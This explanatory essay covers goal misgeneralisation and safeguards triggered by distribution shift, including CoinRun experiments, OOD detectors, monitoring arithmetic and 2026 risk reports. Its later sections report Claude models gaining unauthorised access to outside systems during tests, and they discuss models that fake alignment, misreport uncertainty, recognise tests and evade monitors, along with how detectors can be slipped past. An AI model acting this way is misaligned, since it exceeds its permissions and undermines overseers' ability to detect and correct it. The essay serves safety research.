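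Another test resembles goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, so Alice could have meant her reward to track either one. In the test, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot went to the target that both sensors agreed on.

Choosing the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models is a similar rule, but the models can all make the same error. Inverse reward design deliberately includes candidate rewards that disagree about whatever was missing from training, though it still fails if none of them is close to the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and their method requires so much planning that it would be hard to use in complex environments.

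The same calculation would also lead the robot to avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold instead of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer about the remaining candidates to be essential. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) offers a way to start with fewer candidates. Designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence.

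### Asking which goal was meant

Concept extrapolation means safely extending the concepts an agent learned in training to new situations. In the paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It learned to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved the images from the first 50 steps.

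The algorithm compared these images with those from training and produced two possible reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could then look at one typical high-scoring image for each and choose the intended goal. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels using the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version of the agent received no human answer and maximised the average of the two functions. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

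| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% |

The best measure is the improvement over the agent that simply moves right, since that agent hits coins only by accident. It was 3.6 percentage points for the ordinary agent and 16.2 for ACE with a human answer. Giving one answer about the goal also takes much less effort than keeping a mentor on call throughout every level. But ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result.

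The comparison is not entirely fair either, because ACE practised in the new levels and the ordinary agent did not. Though short compared with the 200 million steps of original training, this practice may have helped, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this practice from that of the better reward. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the paper does not explain in detail how it finds the two reward functions.

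The method would be riskier outside a game. ACE had to explore the new levels before anyone had confirmed its goal, which in Alice's example could mean driving into lava. The prudent version also maximises an average, which favoured the lava route in the earlier example. It worked in CoinRun because neither possible goal was harmful.

### When stopping is dangerous

Abstaining and quitting help only if it is safe to do nothing. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and a surgical robot that stops mid-operation may harm the patient. ToolEmu's simulated tools include an emergency dispatch system, where quitting could leave a caller without an ambulance. Stopping can also be useless, as it was for most of the sliding-box accidents in Haider and colleagues' robot-arm experiment.

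Whether to stop also depends on how often an alarm is followed by a real error. Suppose the normal policy makes a serious mistake after one alarm in ten, and the mistake causes a loss of 100 units. Carrying on then loses 10 units on average. If an office robot loses 1 unit by standing still, it should stop. If a car loses an average of 30 units by stopping in a motorway lane, it should carry on rather than stop there. If pulling over loses only 4, the car should do that instead. A useful fallback policy therefore has to suit the situation, and it may require skills that the system has not practised in unfamiliar conditions.

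Sometimes no option is safe. Plaut argues that the system should then leave the decision to a supervisor, who may choose to take the risk. Because people can be slow to respond, the system still needs a safe fallback policy to follow while it waits.

Asking for help also takes up people's time. Suppose 1,000 agents each take one step per second, and a person needs 30 seconds to answer a question. If the agents ask at 0.1% of steps, 30 people must answer questions continuously. If a detector flags 5% of familiar steps, a rate common in tests, and every flag prompts a question, the agents need 1,500 people, more than one per agent.

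Abstaining needs no staff, but the agent gives up whatever it could have achieved and learns nothing about the situations it avoids. Quitting partway through a task can also waste the work already done or cause new problems. Keeping several candidate rewards lets the agent continue working, but each extra candidate can rule out more actions. In one version of inverse reward design that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly about every route, which amounts to abstaining.

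## Could safeguards triggered by distribution shift reduce the risk of losing control of AI?

Asking for help, abstaining and quitting all have drawbacks, so they make sense only if serious failures tend to happen in unfamiliar situations and developers have no way to prevent them with fewer drawbacks. Plaut argues that this is often the case. Developers presumably would not release a system that had behaved badly during training, so if it behaves badly after release, the likely cause is a difference between its training and its new surroundings. Jailbreaks fit this pattern too, because an attacker deliberately writes a prompt unlike those the model learned to refuse.

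Plaut acknowledges exceptions. Developers may have missed a rare failure in testing, or noticed one and accepted it. Several AI systems that would each be safe alone may also cause harm together.

Plaut finds that none of three other ways to deal with distribution shift solves the problem. Developers could try to train a system on every situation it might meet, but some situations don't exist yet during training. They could rely on the system to generalise correctly, but the coffee robot cannot learn from its training data whether it may break a vase. Or people could check every action before the system takes it, but that would require at least one person per system, and people would often be too slow. An AI supervisor would be faster, but it could also misgeneralise.

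Plaut therefore prefers that the system ask for supervision when it needs it, so that one person can supervise many systems. Even if there are still too few supervisors, Plaut would not deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but expects that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so.

A safeguard triggered by distribution shift could affect two of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for active loss of control. It could make a system less inclined to undermine human control if developers use it in training, and it could reduce the system's opportunities to do so if they use it as a monitor after release. It does not reduce the third condition, the system's capability.

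### Precedents in aviation and driving

Engineers already combine monitors with fallback policies in other complex systems. Since 2014, F-16 fighter jets have carried a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot.

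United Nations Regulation No. 157 requires a similar safeguard in cars with automated systems that keep them in their lane on motorways. The car must detect when it is leaving the conditions it was approved for and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must slow to a stop by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt.

In both cases, engineers could specify in advance what should trigger the fallback, and could test the fallback manoeuvres. The fighter's monitor checks for one known danger using well-understood physics, and the car checks conditions such as the type of road. Neither has to detect unfamiliar situations in general. But nobody can list all the conditions in which a general-purpose AI system should work, or name one action that would always be a safe fallback for it.

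The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning comes closer to OOD detection. The agency asks developers to monitor whether a network's inputs stay within the range and distribution where they have shown the network works. The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows how hard this is to do usefully, since their OOD monitor was barely more likely to reject an error than a correct output.

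These precedents are good evidence that a monitor with a tested fallback can work when the danger is known, but much weaker evidence that unfamiliarity is a good trigger for the fallback. Developers can still apply the same approach to narrow uses of AI, for example by listing the servers a coding agent may contact and stopping it if it tries to contact any other.

### Would an AI far from its training data still be competent?

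If AI systems always lost their competence in unfamiliar situations, distribution shift would cause accidents but would be unlikely to cause active loss of control. A serious argument supports part of this idea. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, improves a part of a network only if that part affects the network's behaviour on the training data. It therefore wouldn't make a part intelligent if that part did nothing during training. Competently pursuing a harmful goal takes intelligence, so it must rely on parts of the network that were active in training.

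A well-trained system can lose its intended goal in an unfamiliar situation and stay competent, because a part that was useful in training can keep working there and serve a different goal. The argument about gradient descent therefore does not imply the stronger conjecture that any situation unfamiliar enough to make such a system lose its intended goal would also make it lose its competence, so that it fails like the cleaning robot that drives into a glass pane and stays there. The CoinRun agent lost its intended goal but stayed competent. Although it comes from a simple game, this one case is enough to refute the conjecture as a general rule.

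A system can stay competent after it stops pursuing the intended goal, because its competence and its goal may depend on different patterns in the training data. The cleaning robot's grip depends on the shapes of objects, which are much the same in every building. Its choice of what to throw away depends on rubbish being on the floor and belongings being on desks. When a phone falls off a desk, only the second pattern fails, so the robot can still pick up the phone but may throw it away.

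The argument about gradient descent still gives some reason for hope. If harmful behaviour relies on parts of a network that were active in training, researchers may be able to find those parts before the system meets an unfamiliar situation. A part that does nothing until a secret trigger appears would be much harder to find. However, activity on training data may not be enough to identify a goal. Langosco and colleagues had to alter the game to find out what the CoinRun agent had learned.

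Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses a paper by Anthropic researchers who measured how consistent a model's errors are when it attempts the same problem many times. They divided the errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. For numerical answers, the relationship is

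average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and a variance of 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has a bias of 0 and a variance of 9. The average squared error is 9 for both, but only the first model always errs in the same direction.

The researchers found that errors became more scattered as tasks became harder. They predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Kinne accepts the measurements but objects to the conclusion that organisations should therefore concentrate on preventing accidents. The method requires a known right answer to every problem, so it can't show how models behave in open-ended work, which often has no right answer.

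A task can also be unfamiliar without being hard. Moving the coin makes a CoinRun level no harder, but agents trained with different random seeds all made the same mistake. Even if most errors are scattered, the consistent ones matter more for loss of control. They are also harder to detect, because comparing the outputs of an ensemble or a set of repeated answers reveals variance but not a shared bias.

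### Confident errors and faulty detectors

If an agent is confident about a wrong goal, a detector based on its confidence will not trigger. Plaut suggests designing the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, which gives it a reason to ask for help.

Suppose an agent earns 10 if it acts on the right goal and loses 10 if it acts on the wrong one. It can instead ask a mentor, which costs 1 and guarantees the right action, for a total of 9. If p is the probability it gives to its preferred goal, it should ask whenever

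10p − 10(1 − p) < 9

So the agent should ask if p is below 0.95. If acting on the wrong goal would lose 1,000 instead of 10, it should ask if p is below about 0.999. The agent asks more often when the stakes are higher, as it should. But an agent that has wrongly become certain of its goal has no reason to ask. The approach depends on training that preserves doubt about everything the training data left open, and developers would have to make sure this doubt carries over to new situations.

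Detectors can also misgeneralise. Plaut makes this objection to AI supervisors, and it applies equally to detectors trained on data. In the MOOD experiments, for instance, the guard learned to treat all tool calls as safe.

A detector's task is easier than a supervisor's because it only has to recognise that a situation is new, not decide what to do about it. Even an unreliable detector can be useful if it fails in different situations from the agent. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10% of unfamiliar situations and a detector misses 20% of them. If the two failures are independent, the agent goes wrong without an alarm in only 2% of cases. If the detector misses every situation in which the agent goes wrong, the figure stays at 10%.

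A detector and an agent could plausibly fail on the same inputs if they learn from the same data or use the same features. For example, a detector might compress each of the cleaning robot's camera images and raise an alarm if it can't reconstruct the image accurately. If the robot goes out through a fire exit, the sky and traffic will probably set off the alarm. But if another company's robot starts delivering parcels to the office floor, that robot may look enough like ordinary furniture for the detector to reconstruct it well. The cleaning robot might then throw away the parcels without setting off the alarm.

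### Agents that change their own situation

A capable agent may write new software, contact new people and create situations that nobody has seen before. The number of alarms could therefore rise with the agent's abilities, and supervision matters most when those abilities are greatest.

Developers could regularly refit the detector to the agent's recent activity, but this might hide a gradual change. Suppose the detector is set to flag the 5% of ordinary activity with the highest unfamiliarity scores. Each week, the agent's activity shifts enough to raise its average score by 0.2 standard deviations, and the developers refit the detector to the previous week. The detector then flags about 7.5% of activity every week, which may not attract attention. After 20 weeks, the total shift is 4 standard deviations, and the original detector would flag 99% of activity. Keeping the original detector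 would reveal the change, but it would eventually flag almost every action.

A safeguard may work better if it checks actions before the agent takes them, as Plaut and colleagues' algorithm for asking a mentor does. The agent would then have to ask before doing anything new. This is practical only if new actions are rare enough for a person to review them.

All these safeguards become less useful if the system works against them. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, but replies that the method is meant for training aligned systems, possibly even after release, and not for catching misaligned ones. This is reasonable, but it means that the method could only make a wrong goal less likely to arise, and developers would need other safeguards in case one did. A detector outside the agent would not have to rely on the agent's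 reports, although it would still have the other weaknesses of detectors.

A related problem is that a model may recognise when developers are testing it. Plaut describes the change from being supervised to unsupervised as a critical distribution shift, because a system that only pretends to be aligned would start misbehaving then. An OOD detector might not flag this change even if the model noticed it, since the tasks themselves could look ordinary.

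Developers can respond by making tests more like real use. A detector could help by comparing test conversations with real ones. If it easily told them apart, the tests would need to be more realistic. An AUROC near 0.5, which is no better than chance, would be encouraging but would not prove that a more capable model couldn't tell the difference.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even a detector that no system tries to evade has to cope with the rarity of serious misbehaviour. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor has a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1%, similar to the average for the best monitor in the MOOD experiments. It would produce

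- 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 justified alarms
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 2,200 would be justified, and five or six harmful actions a day would raise no alarm. If each alarm took two minutes to check, the company would need about 42 people working eight hours a day, and they would have to stay alert through thousands of false alarms to notice the few real ones. For half of the alarms to be justified at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 220,000.

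A second monitor can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it reviews every alarm from the first, keeps 90% of the justified ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. People would then receive about 104 alarms a day, of which four would be justified. This calculation assumes that the two monitors' errors are unrelated. The second monitor also can't catch harmful actions that the first one missed.

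A monitor may be more likely to catch a dangerous plan than a single harmful action, because gaining control of important systems would probably take many steps. If a plan has five harmful steps and the monitor has a 45% chance of catching each, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%. This also assumes that the monitor's errors are independent. In the MOOD experiments, the monitor caught less than 3% of deceptive behaviour involving tools. At 3% per step, the chance of at least one alarm would be only about 14%.

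Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real search for rare events. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models did. The search that selected those transcripts had missed some others that also involved internet access, and one of these contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious, or one incident for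 every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

The search shows that two-stage monitoring is possible on a very large scale if an AI system does most of the reviewing. But a monitor can't catch anything in transcripts it never receives, and a search after the event can't prevent the incidents it finds. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August.

An alarm during the tests might have been more useful, because there was much more time to intervene than in the robot-arm experiment. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the sessions lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's investigation found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The tasks had become dangerous because the test environment was not what the developers intended. A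 simple rule blocking test machines from contacting public addresses could have prevented this without a general measure of unfamiliarity.

### Safeguards in late 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations and is therefore closer to goal misgeneralisation. The company considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that it has not discovered. For undiscovered context-dependent misalignment, it mainly claims instead that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

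Those safeguards include monitoring that reviews activity afterwards and measures that can block an action, such as classifiers and isolated computing environments. Anthropic lists limitations of its assessment, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Either would make tests before release less informative about behaviour in new situations.

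In October, Anthropic repeated some of these warnings to investors in a filing for its planned stock market listing. According to IBTimes UK, the company acknowledges in the filing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. It also warns that more capable models have become better at getting around oversight, and that AI systems used to assess other models have misbehaved. The last warning matters for any plan to have one AI system review another's alarms.

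Outside organisations have begun to examine such risks. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, presents a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Three of its researchers later reviewed Anthropic's August assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agree that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They describe the company's evidence as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubt that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also rate Anthropic's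 monitoring lower than the published evidence would suggest, because of examples that the company left out of the public version.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. If they are right that limited capability is the main reason for the low risk, the risk will grow as models improve, unless alignment training or safeguards improve too.
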